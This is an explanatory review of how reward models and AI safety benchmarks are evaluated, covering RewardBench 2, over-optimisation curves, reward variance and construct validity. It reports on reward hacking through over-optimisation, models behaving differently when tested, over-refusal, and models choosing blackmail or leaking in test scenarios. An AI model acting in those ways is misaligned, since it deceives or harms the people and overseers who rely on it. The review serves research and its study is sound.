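The Ties domain tests reward models on prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Suppose a reward model scores red at 4.0, green at 3.8, violet at 3.5, brown at 2.6 and grey at 1.1. It meets the first condition because every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. The second condition is that the gap between the lowest right answer and the highest wrong one must be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest right answers. The reward model meets this condition too, since the gaps are 0.9 and 0.5. If brown had scored 3.2, the first gap would have been 0.3, and the reward model would have met only the first condition. The domain's score is a weighted combination of the two, but the leaderboard's notes don't give the weights.

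The second condition matters for PPO. If a reward model arbitrarily scores red much higher than other colors, PPO would train the policy to name red nearly every time.

### The leaderboard, then and since

Malik and colleagues tested more than 100 reward models. The best was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with an average score of 84.1. It scored 98.4 on Focus and 96.7 on Safety but only 66.3 on precise instructions, which was still the highest score in that domain among the 21 leading models the paper lists. Fifteen of the 21 scored 50 or less there. A developer who wants a policy to follow exact requests has reason to worry about nearly all of these models.

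If each item is treated as an independent observation, the 66.3, which is based on 160 items, has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, and the average of 84.1 has a margin of about 2 points. Small differences between neighbours on the leaderboard therefore mean little.

The Skywork model was still a standard of comparison a year later. In June 2026, *Skill-RM* (2026) compared the Skywork model's score of 84.1 with the 82.9 scored by Skill-RM, a new method in which a large language model judges answers using written evaluation instructions. Papers like this one compare only selected models, so they can't establish which reward model leads now. The order also depends on the benchmark. The Skywork model led 92.8 to 84.2 on RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a reward model, while Skill-RM led 85.2 to 80.0 on JudgeBench, which was designed for language models acting as judges.

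These scores don't by themselves show whether a reward model will produce a better trained model, and Malik and colleagues got different answers to that question for best-of-N and PPO.

### Self-preference and inherited values

Developers build reward models from language models, and a reward model keeps some of the original model's preferences. Malik and colleagues tested for one of these preferences. They collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and had many reward models score every answer. Because reward models use different scales, the researchers converted the scores for each prompt into ranks and averaged the ranks.

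The reward models tested had a slight but statistically significant lean towards answers from their own base model's family. Those built on Llama ranked Llama's answers higher than other reward models did, and the same was true for Qwen and Tulu. Training data also mattered, since reward models trained on Tulu's preference labels ranked Tulu's answers higher. But the lean towards the base model's family remained among reward models with the same training data. If one family had written all of a benchmark's answers, reward models from that family might get an unfair advantage or handicap, which is why most domains of RewardBench 2 use answers from many models.

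*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) extends the concern from writing style to values. It includes ten open reward models, all from the Llama 3 or Gemma 2 families, that ranked between 3rd and 40th on RewardBench's leaderboard in September 2025. If a bias comes from the base model, a developer who switches from one high-ranking reward model to another may well keep that bias.

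A leaderboard is a poor guide to this kind of inheritance. The builders chose items whose right answers few people would dispute, and left out those where people disagree about how a model should behave. Lambert said in VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production* that the second version was meant to "reflect better how humans actually judge AI outputs in practice". The prompts do come from real use, but the labels mostly record whether an answer is correct, stays on topic or follows a rule. This makes the benchmark more objective, but a high score is weak evidence of how a reward model treats, for example, two defensible answers to a political question. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* makes the same point in its title. The builders' claim that testing reveals values therefore holds more for direct testing in general, including studies of self-preference, than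 for the benchmark scores people usually quote.

A single score also can't distinguish an answer that everyone finds mediocre from one that half of readers love and half hate. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that refines random noise into a score. Repeating this process for the same answer produces a spread of scores. They compared these spreads with repeated human ratings and found that the scores separated into more distinct clusters as people disagreed more. A benchmark that checks only which answer comes first uses only the average of each spread.

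### Other benchmarks

Several groups have built benchmarks for abilities that RewardBench 2 covers thinly or not at all. Some alter RewardBench's own items, and others test reward models that score something besides a written answer, such as a video or a record of actions. Benchmarks from 2026 include *RMGAP*, which tests whether reward models cope with diverse preferences; *OSReward*, which deals with language models that operate a computer; *IsoVRBench*, which deals with generated video; and *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, which deals with robots.

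| Benchmark | What it tests | Form of the test |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench (2024) | Spotting small errors despite differences in style | Pairs of answers in three styles each |
| RMB (2024) | 49 everyday situations, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness | Pairs and best-of-N, with preferences from a language model |
| M-RewardBench (2024) | Use in many languages | RewardBench's prompts in other languages |
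| ReWordBench (2025) | Steadiness under typing errors and paraphrase | Altered RewardBench items |
| AgentRewardBench (2025) | Judging the work of web agents | Records of an agent's actions |
| *RMGAP* (2026) | Diverse preferences | Pairs, best-of-N and consistency of ranking |
| *OSReward* (2026) | Judging computer tasks | A verdict of success or failure |
| *IsoVRBench* (2026) | Judging generated video | Pairs made without human labels |
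| RRM-Bench-1K (2026) | Judging robots' work | Recordings of real robots |

RM-Bench gives the clearest picture of progress. Each prompt has a right and a wrong answer, each written in three styles from plain to elaborate, and the benchmark tests a reward model on every pairing of right and wrong. The hard cases pair a plainer right answer with a more elaborate wrong one. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that Skywork's earlier 27-billion-parameter model gets 88.9% on easy cases and 42.1% on hard ones. The hard score is worse than guessing, so style was leading the model to the wrong answer. Skywork's newer 8-billion-parameter model gets 86.5% on the hard cases, and a version trained on 40 million pairs gets 93.5%, and 96.0% on average across all cases. Scores on RM-Bench are therefore nearing the maximum, much as they did on the first RewardBench.

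General benchmarks may also overlap more than their designs suggest, but for someone choosing among decent reward models, a second benchmark adds more information than the reported correlations imply. Across 17 of their own reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, and 0.97 between RewardBench 2 and the original RewardBench. Three of those models were deliberately made bad by training them on reversed labels, and any sound benchmark would rank them last. Without them, the correlations in the paper's published scores fall to about 0.78 with RM-Bench and 0.90 with the original.

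The way a benchmark scores ties can be enough to change its ranking. In *IsoVRBench*, some reward models often express no preference between two videos. VisionReward, which expressed no preference on 21% of pairs, ranks seventh out of nine if ties count as wrong, but second if they are left out, as they are in most published benchmarks. Which treatment is fairer depends on the use. A filter for training data can discard ties with little loss, whereas best-of-N has to return an output.

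Tests of robots, unlike tests of written answers, must account for success that is later undone, as when a robot puts a cup on a shelf and then knocks it off. RRM-Bench-1K therefore includes labels that take credit away when the robot loses progress. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* argues that a reward model needs to be more accurate the more pressure training puts on it, so one that is good enough to sort finished recordings may not be good enough to guide a robot's learning moment by moment.

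All the benchmarks in the table are fixed sets of items. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) reviews doubts that accuracy on a narrow fixed set carries over to new cases.

### Checkers, rubrics and judges

In mathematics and programming, developers now train policies with rewards from an automatic checker, which compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code against tests. Wang and colleagues point out that this allows training without a learned reward model, but that open-ended requests still depend on one because they have no such source of truth. Maths makes up a sixth of RewardBench 2's overall score, so the domain scores are more useful than the overall score to a developer who has a checker for maths and needs a reward model for everything else.

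Checkers also need testing when they judge more than arithmetic and code. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines several methods that train a language model with an automatic reward for factual accuracy. The study used each method's reward to score the answers from every method, adjusting for length. The results differed from one reward to another and from those of independent factuality benchmarks. The reward from one method, FLAME, ranked the base model's answers above those of the model FLAME had trained. Another ranked its own model's answers first only because all the others failed its formatting check. The study concludes that these rewards depend more on length, format or brevity than on the accuracy that the benchmarks measure. Researchers found the same faults in learned reward models years ago.

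A rubric is a written list of what a good answer should contain. For the wasps' nest, it might give points for waiting until dusk and for calling a professional if the nest is large, and take points away for any mention of fire. A language model then checks the answer against the list. This makes the standard visible, unlike a learned score, but the list may omit something important and the model may apply it badly. *Skill-RM* compares two reward models made from Qwen3-8B. The rubric-based model scored 67.3 on RewardBench 2, while Skywork's ordinary scoring model scored 78.2. Their training data differed, so the rubrics don't explain the whole gap, but a visible standard evidently doesn't guarantee a more accurate reward.

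Language models that check answers against rubrics, or say which answer is better, are called judges. RewardBench 2 tests judges in two ways and reports the better result. The judge either sees all four answers and picks one, or rates each from 1 to 10 without seeing the others. Judges tend to give several answers the same rating, so a two-way tie for first place that includes the right answer earns half a mark. A four-way tie earns a quarter, so a judge that gives every answer the same rating scores the same as random guessing.

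Judges and scoring models have different strengths. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, scored 89.8 on maths, against 77.6 for the leading Skywork scoring model, but only 80.5 on Focus, against 98.4. Its Safety score of 88.1 is harder to interpret because Google's content filters may have blocked some requests. If so, the score partly reflects those filters and not the model's judgement. Small judges can be very weak in some areas. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, working without a rubric, picked the right answer on 26.67% of precise-instruction items, barely above chance, but on 71.33% of Safety items.

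The order of the answers can also affect a judge's decision. *VERA* (2026) controls for this by presenting each set of four answers in four different orders and averaging the results. The paper's method keeps a judge up to date by periodically training it further on new preferences, none chosen with safety in mind. The updated judges improved on all five of RewardBench 2's other domains, but on Safety the 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy fell from 81.43% to 50.36%, and the 14-billion-parameter judge's fell from 81.09% to 57.29%. A developer who watched only the average could easily miss this, because gains of just over six points in each of the other domains would offset the smaller judge's loss.

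## The case for judging a reward model by the model it trains

Reward-model benchmarks use a fixed set of answers, whereas during training the policy writes the answers and the reward model's scores change what it writes next. Some researchers therefore argue that developers should judge a reward model by the policy it trains. A test on ordinary answers may not show how soon over-optimisation will begin. Accuracy also doesn't measure the gaps between scores, so training with a very accurate reward model can still be very slow.

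### Over-optimisation

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this happens with reward models. Human labels for every stage of every run would have cost too much, so they replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer it scored higher as the better one, and the researchers used 90,000 of those pairs to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, levelled off and eventually fell.

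To plot this they needed a measure of how far optimisation had gone, and they used the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. Best-of-N has a formula for it. Let u be the share of the policy's possible answers that a given answer outscores. For a random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N answers, its density is N·uᴺ⁻¹, which is highest near 1. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density, and the average of log u for the winning answer is −1/N, so:

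KL = log N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 16, this is 2.7726 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The distance then grows slowly, to 5.9 nats at N = 1,000 and 10 nats at N = 60,000.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. It is nearly exact when each possible answer is so improbable that the N samples are almost certainly all different. If a model writes only two answers, each half the time, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is. The formula is therefore more reliable for long answers than for one-word ones.

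Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that two curves fitted the gain in gold score, R:

best-of-N: R = d(a − b·d)

PPO: R = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, a is the initial return on optimisation and b is how fast that return shrinks. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. The PPO curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Suppose, for illustration, that a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-N. With N = 16 answers per prompt, the gain is 0.99. It peaks at 1.25 when N is about 1,400 and falls to 1.16 by N = 60,000.

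Gao and colleagues give the two coefficients different explanations. A proxy score is the true quality plus some error, so picking the highest scores also picks large errors. If the errors vary as much as true quality does, only half of the proxy's gain is real. Such noise reduces the coefficient a, but it can't make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

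Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve from data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so optimizing hard against them lowered the gold score less. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same distance. A KL penalty worked like stopping early, since it limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at a given distance. They warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

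A benchmark of ordinary answers tests the reward model roughly where optimisation starts, but the point at which further optimisation makes answers worse depends on how the reward model scores answers that the policy hasn't yet learned to write. However, Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out labels were equally robust to best-of-N sampling, whatever their size and amount of training data. If that held widely, a fixed test could predict robustness, though it would need to measure loss, which reflects the gaps between scores, and not just accuracy.

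The gold model is also a reward model, and its mistakes count as truth in these experiments. Gao and colleagues list this as the main limitation because it hides any further decline caused by the difference between the labels and what people really want.

### Later work on the curves

The PPO curve also fits results outside its original setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies it to methods, such as DPO, that have no separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold score, the curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Over-optimisation therefore still occurs without a separate reward model.

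Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their idealised model, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K passes about log M, moving the policy further brings little benefit and risks over-optimisation. More data raises the maximum gain only slowly. A 500-fold increase, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises √log M by about 40%.

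They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in peak gain when the labels were clean, and about 95 to 96% when they were noisy. For the smallest proxies, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for slow growth. The tests covered only best-of-N and a reweighting of stored answers that approximates RLHF. Nobody has yet shown that the formula predicts the results of training a policy.

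*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) gives the most direct support for judging a reward model by the model it trains. The researchers trained language models of several sizes to judge short stories. Some judges only named the better of two stories, while others reasoned in writing first. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. The researchers then used both types to train policies by online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and the judge picks the winners. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the judge that didn't reason first produced the policy with the higher peak rating from the gold judge, despite being less accurate.

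In one of their runs, training had raised a reasoning judge's accuracy from about 60% to 83%. The policy trained with this judge reached a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. At the same step, the policy trained with the original, untrained judge had a rating of 542.

A serious weakness of this evidence is that the gold judge also answers without reasoning, so it may have favoured policies trained with judges of the same kind. When a different language model compared a sample of the stories, the less accurate judges' policies won 42 of 80 comparisons, close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a highly rated policy had the same opening line, so the gold judge may have rewarded a formula. The study gives good reason to doubt that accuracy is enough to choose a judge for training, but weaker reason to think that the less accurate judges led to better stories.

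### Accuracy and reward variance

Slow training is a separate problem, and it can occur even with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace it to a quantity they call reward variance. For a given prompt and policy, this is:

reward variance = average of (r − r̄)² over the answers the policy writes

Here r is the score of an answer and r̄ is the policy's average score. Answers that the policy almost never writes barely affect reward variance, so it measures how much the reward model's scores differ among the answers the policy is likely to give.

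If all those answers get the same score, the policy gradient is zero. PPO and similar algorithms use this gradient to update the policy, so they get no information about which answer to favour. Some developers already use this fact to choose training prompts. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes methods that drop prompts the policy nearly always passes or fails, or that sample prompts in proportion to the variance of their rewards.

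Razin and colleagues proved that when reward variance is low, the average reward can rise only slowly, whether measured by the proxy or the true reward. The minimum time for a given improvement scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so a variance one thousandth as large makes it ten times as long. The gradient starts small, and they showed that it can't grow quickly.

They also proved that for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to improve it, and an almost wholly inaccurate one that improves it fast. The inaccurate one works by giving a single good answer a far higher score than everything else. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models work well and others badly, and the proof doesn't imply that accurate ones are usually slow.

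The proofs assume exact gradients and extremely small steps. The comparison between accurate and inaccurate reward models also assumes a "tabular" policy, which has a separate parameter for every possible answer. A real language model uses the same parameters for all answers, so raising the probability of one usually changes the probabilities of similar ones.

### Three answers and two reward models

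A less accurate reward model can train a better model than a more accurate one does. For example, suppose a policy gives three answers, each a third of the time.

| Answer | True value | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.9 |

Reward model A ranks every pair correctly. B gets one pair of the three wrong, because it prefers answer 2 to answer 3.

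A softmax policy assigns each answer a number called a logit, and the answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. In a small policy-gradient step, each logit changes in proportion to the answer's probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. A's average score is 0.51, so the three logits change by −0.0033, 0 and +0.0033. B's average is 0.633, so they change by −0.211, +0.122 and +0.089.

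The effect of each change on the policy's average true value follows the same pattern. It equals the answer's probability times the amount by which its true value exceeds the average of 0.5, which gives −1/6, 0 and +1/6. Multiplying and adding:

A: (−1/6)(−0.0033) + (1/6)(0.0033) = 0.0011

B: (−1/6)(−0.211) + (1/6)(0.089) = 0.05

Without rounding, the second figure is 45 times the first. B's mistake does no harm at this stage, because answer 2 is exactly as good as the policy's average.

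The mistake matters later in training. B raises the average true value from 0.50 to a peak of about 0.64. After the same amount of training, A has raised it only to 0.51. But B scores answer 2 highest, so with no KL penalty the policy moves towards giving that answer every time, and the true value falls back towards 0.5. With A, it eventually approaches 1. B is therefore the better choice for a short training run, and A for a very long one.

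The gaps don't affect best-of-N, so with A it always returns the best answer in the sample. Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, so their objection to accuracy applies to training, not selection.

### The experiments

To test the theory on language models, Razin and colleagues treated ArmoRM, which once led RewardBench, as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on its labels, one using only answers from the policy itself, one using only answers from a public dataset, and three using mixtures of the two. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. On a common scale, the sixth model's scores had a variance of 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the others.

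Each reward model was then used to train a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. The sixth reward model improved the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the imperfect reward models even raised the true reward more than training on ArmoRM's own scores did. With longer training, that lead disappeared because the true reward levelled off sooner under an imperfect reward model and could decline.

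After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers and −0.51 for accuracy on the dataset's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

The negative correlations owe much to the experiment's design. It used only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to be perfectly accurate but slow. Among the other five, accuracy on the policy's own answers rose with variance, from 58.7% to 66.0%, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered. Accuracy on the dataset's answers was the misleading measure, since it was lowest, at 63.0%, for the reward model with the highest variance. The results are therefore stronger evidence for testing on the policy's own answers than for abandoning accuracy.

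High variance isn't enough by itself either. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The lowest-scoring model had the highest variance for every policy, and the rewards it gave rose the most during training, but it was too inaccurate for this to improve the true reward much. The best of the four reward models varied from policy to policy.

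### Rescaling, and the policy's part in variance

An obvious reply is that the scores can simply be multiplied, since doubling every score quadruples the variance without changing any ranking. In the three-answer example, B's advantage came entirely from the scale of its scores. When each reward model's scores are divided by their standard deviation, the gap between answers 3 and 1 becomes 2.45 for A and 2.00 for B, and A improves the policy about 1.2 times as fast as B.

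Some training algorithms already standardise reward scores. GRPO, a relative of PPO, does so within each group of answers it samples for a prompt. Raychev and colleagues point out that multiplying all the rewards in a group by the same number then has almost no effect. A low-variance reward model is therefore less of a handicap under GRPO than the theory for raw scores might suggest.

Razin and colleagues answer this in two ways. Their experiments had already put the reward models on a common scale, so the remaining differences in variance were not just differences in units. A reward model can score good and terrible answers far apart but score the answers a policy actually writes almost the same, and multiplying all its scores by one number doesn't change the ratio between those gaps. Razin and colleagues also argue that enlarging small differences enlarges the noise too, because developers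 estimate the gradient from a limited sample of answers. In preliminary experiments, rescaling did not change the trends they had found. Standardising within each group is more targeted than a single multiplier, but it also magnifies errors when the real differences are small.

Another reply is that reward variance can't simply become an extra column on a leaderboard, because it depends on the policy. Suppose a better policy gives answer 1 only 1% of the time and splits the rest equally between answers 2 and 3. B's variance falls from 0.20 to about 0.01, and training with B now lowers the true value from the first step, because almost all the policy has left to learn from B is B's wrong preference for answer 2. A fixed benchmark would give B the same score for both policies, even though training with B at first helps the weaker one.

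### Training runs and tests on the policy's own answers

The most direct alternative is to train a policy with the reward model and measure the result, as Malik and colleagues did with some of their reward models when they checked RewardBench 2. Wen and colleagues, among others, have found that the more accurate reward model doesn't always produce the better policy. Preference Proxy Evaluations, another benchmark, is designed to predict the outcome without a full training run. Such a run reflects speed, over-optimisation and the influence of the starting policy together. But it is expensive, its result may not carry over to another policy or algorithm, and the trained policy's answers still need a judge, which in most of the experiments above was another model.

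An option that takes fewer resources is to apply the benchmark's method to the policy's own answers. The developer samples the policy's answers to the prompts it will train on, has trusted labellers compare some of them, and reports the reward model's accuracy on those pairs together with its variance.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) go further and weight each mistake by the harm it would do in training. A wrong score for an answer the policy almost never gives has little effect, and scoring a mediocre answer too low can even help. Suppose a policy gives a useless answer 50% of the time, a mediocre one (worth 0.5) 49% of the time and an excellent one (worth 1) 1% of the time. With perfectly correct scores, the mediocre answer's logit at first grows about 16 times as fast as the excellent one's, because the policy gives the mediocre answer so much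 more often. Training can then stall on mediocre answers for a long time, and scoring them lower avoids this. These weighted measures usually tracked the results of RLHF better than plain accuracy, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

Any test on the policy's own answers also goes out of date as the policy changes. A developer who tests the reward model before training learns little about how it will perform on the answers the policy writes near the peak of Gao and colleagues' curve, so the developer has to repeat the test with fresh labels. The developer can also use those labels to retrain the reward model. If the developer does this in k rounds over a total distance d, and a and b stay the same, the PPO curve implies an extra gain of b·d·log k. Four rounds instead of one would add about 1.4 × b × d to the final gold score. Gao and colleagues derived this gain from their formula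 and did not test it.

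## The case against taking safety benchmarks at face value

Tests of reward models, policies and finished models usually produce a score. Sceptics argue that many scores labelled as measures of safety measure something else, such as general ability or a readiness to refuse, whether a company, a university or a government runs the test.

The central idea of *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Bean, Kearns and colleagues, is construct validity, which they define as the degree to which a benchmark's score is evidence for a claim about the property it is supposed to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers often measure things they can't observe directly, such as personality. The paper distinguishes the property from the task, which is what the model has to do, and from the metric, which turns the model's responses into a score.

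### What a refusal score would have to show

Suppose a developer sends a model 100 harmful requests, the model refuses 98, and the developer reports a safety score of 98%. Here the property is safety, the task is to respond to the requests, and the metric is the share refused. The score is good evidence that the model refuses those requests, but the developer needs three more kinds of evidence to call it a measure of safety.

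A safety benchmark should first have coverage, or content validity, meaning that its test requests represent every important part of what the developer means by safety. A list of single harmful requests can't detect a model that complies when someone spreads the same request over ten messages, or one that deletes a customer's files during an ordinary job. It also rewards needless refusals, because a model that refused everything, including a nurse's question about overdoses, would score 100%.

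The developer also needs to compare the score with other measures. Models that do well on the list should also do well on other people's tests of harmful compliance (convergent validity), but the score should not just reproduce the results of a test of something different (discriminant validity). If the list ranked models in the same order as a science exam, it would be hard to argue that it measured safety rather than knowledge.

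Finally, a higher score should predict less harm in later use. This is the hardest evidence to collect, partly because serious harm is rare and partly because a model may behave differently when tested. A refusal rate also says nothing about how often people make each kind of request. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, suggest a correction:

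calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests that are of this kind

Suppose a model refuses 98% of requests about self-harm and 98% of requests about weapons. If one request in 1,000 concerns self-harm and one in 100,000 concerns weapons, the model will comply with about 20 self-harm requests and 0.2 weapons requests in every million requests, despite the identical scores. These counts don't show which problem is worse either, because one answer about weapons could do far more damage than many answers about self-harm.

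### What published benchmarks offer as evidence

To find out how often benchmark builders provide such evidence, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini reduced them to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the remaining papers, kept 445, and answered a fixed set of questions about each benchmark.

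| Feature | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of the property | 78.2% |
| A definition that is widely agreed | about 41% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Items chosen at least partly for convenience | 39.3% |
| Comparison with benchmarks of similar properties | 35.2% |
| Comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
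| Any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean they gave the same answer about 76% of the time.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. For the refusal list, they would mean defining safety precisely, removing other causes of failure such as awkward answer formats, and sampling requests from a defined range instead of using whichever ones are convenient. A developer who reused an older list would have to explain its weaknesses. The developer should also check whether models had seen the requests in training, report error bars, study the failures and explain why the score supports the claim. In *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, Bean quotes an academic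 reviewer who called the recommendations "well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper".

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) lists UK AISI among the employers of the 42 researchers involved in the review. Some of the criticism therefore comes from people who work on government testing, though their involvement doesn't make the findings government policy.

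The review covers language-model benchmarks in general, and only 8.1% of them concern alignment. It also leaves out tests that companies release without peer review, and it provides little evidence about the tests AISI keeps private. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks specifically for safety. They found that 170 test only for risks the designers had specified in advance, 143 use a single exchange with the model, and 166 rely mainly on pass rates. Only 36 distinguish degrees of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. Yu and colleagues treat their counts as indicative, but a typical safety benchmark evidently closely resembles the refusal list.

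A benchmark can measure what it is meant to measure even if its builders never checked, so missing evidence does not prove that it is bad. To show that it measures something else, sceptics need results from actual models.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues looked for benchmarks that make it easy to present a gain in general ability as a gain in safety, which they call safetywashing. On these benchmarks, a developer could improve the score just by training a larger model.

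They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put every test on the same scale, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weights that make the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is a model's standardised score on one test, and each w is that test's weight. The resulting single score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the models' test scores. Mixtral 8x22B scored highest, at 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored lowest, at −7.56.

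Next they compared each safety benchmark's ranking of the models with the capability ranking, using Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

In this formula, n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. Ren and colleagues count anything below 40% as low. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

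| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Progress in supervising very able models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
| HarmBench, direct requests | Refusing harmful requests | −18.2% |
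| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinions | −66.8% |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88.6% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely followed models' general ability, including scores on tests of moral knowledge but not on tests of how models tend to behave. The MT-Bench result weakens the case for using human preference as a stand-in for safety, since people tend to prefer answers from more capable models.

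This criticism applies less to the refusal list. HarmBench's direct requests are a test of the same kind, and their correlation with capability was only −18.2%. But a low correlation rules out only one alternative explanation, that the scores reflect capability. A benchmark that gave models random scores would also have a correlation near zero, and Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation doesn't guarantee quality.

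A strongly negative correlation with ability does not make a test independent of ability. WMDP is a knowledge test that gives models a lower safety score the more questions they answer correctly. Its safety scores follow the capability ranking in reverse, and more closely than ETHICS scores follow it. Ren and colleagues approve of WMDP because nobody can claim progress on it just by making a model larger. The same link with ability is not a flaw in AISI's tests of dangerous capabilities, which are meant to measure what models can do.

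The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of property. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, adds the calibration error to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy at a given level of confidence. The first model therefore gets 0.09 and the second 0.24, only because the first is more accurate. Across the chat models, a ranking by Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 20.1% for calibration error alone.

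With only 26 models, the lower correlations are much less precise than those near 80%. If the models were independent, a rough 95% interval for Discrim-Eval's 33.2% would run from about −6% to 64%, so its place in the low group is far from certain. The models aren't independent, because eight of them come from the Qwen family.

It is also unclear what the capability score measures. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that scores extracted this way often act as a proxy for model size. Two separate properties can both increase with size, just as children's height and vocabulary both increase with age, so a correlation between them does not show that a test of one measures the other. Ren and colleagues' figures are consistent with this reading, since TruthfulQA had a correlation of 83.1% with training compute, slightly higher than with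 capability. Their data support the claim that larger models score better on TruthfulQA more strongly than the claim that TruthfulQA measures only general ability.

### Tests of newer models

Ren and colleagues tested models of the Llama 2 and Llama 3 generations. Later studies use different safety tests and measures of ability, so they are not exact repeats, but they support the general point that the link between safety scores and ability depends on the test.

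*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Ability, measured with two knowledge tests, had a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks but only 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks. In fictional scenarios that gave models a chance to blackmail someone or leak information, more able models behaved somewhat worse (−0.44). When the researchers expanded the sample to about 40 models, the correlation became 0.34 for jailbreak resistance and −0.16 for behavior in the fictional scenarios, but these estimates are too uncertain to be sure that either relationship changed. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and LMArena ratings, which come from people's votes on models' answers.

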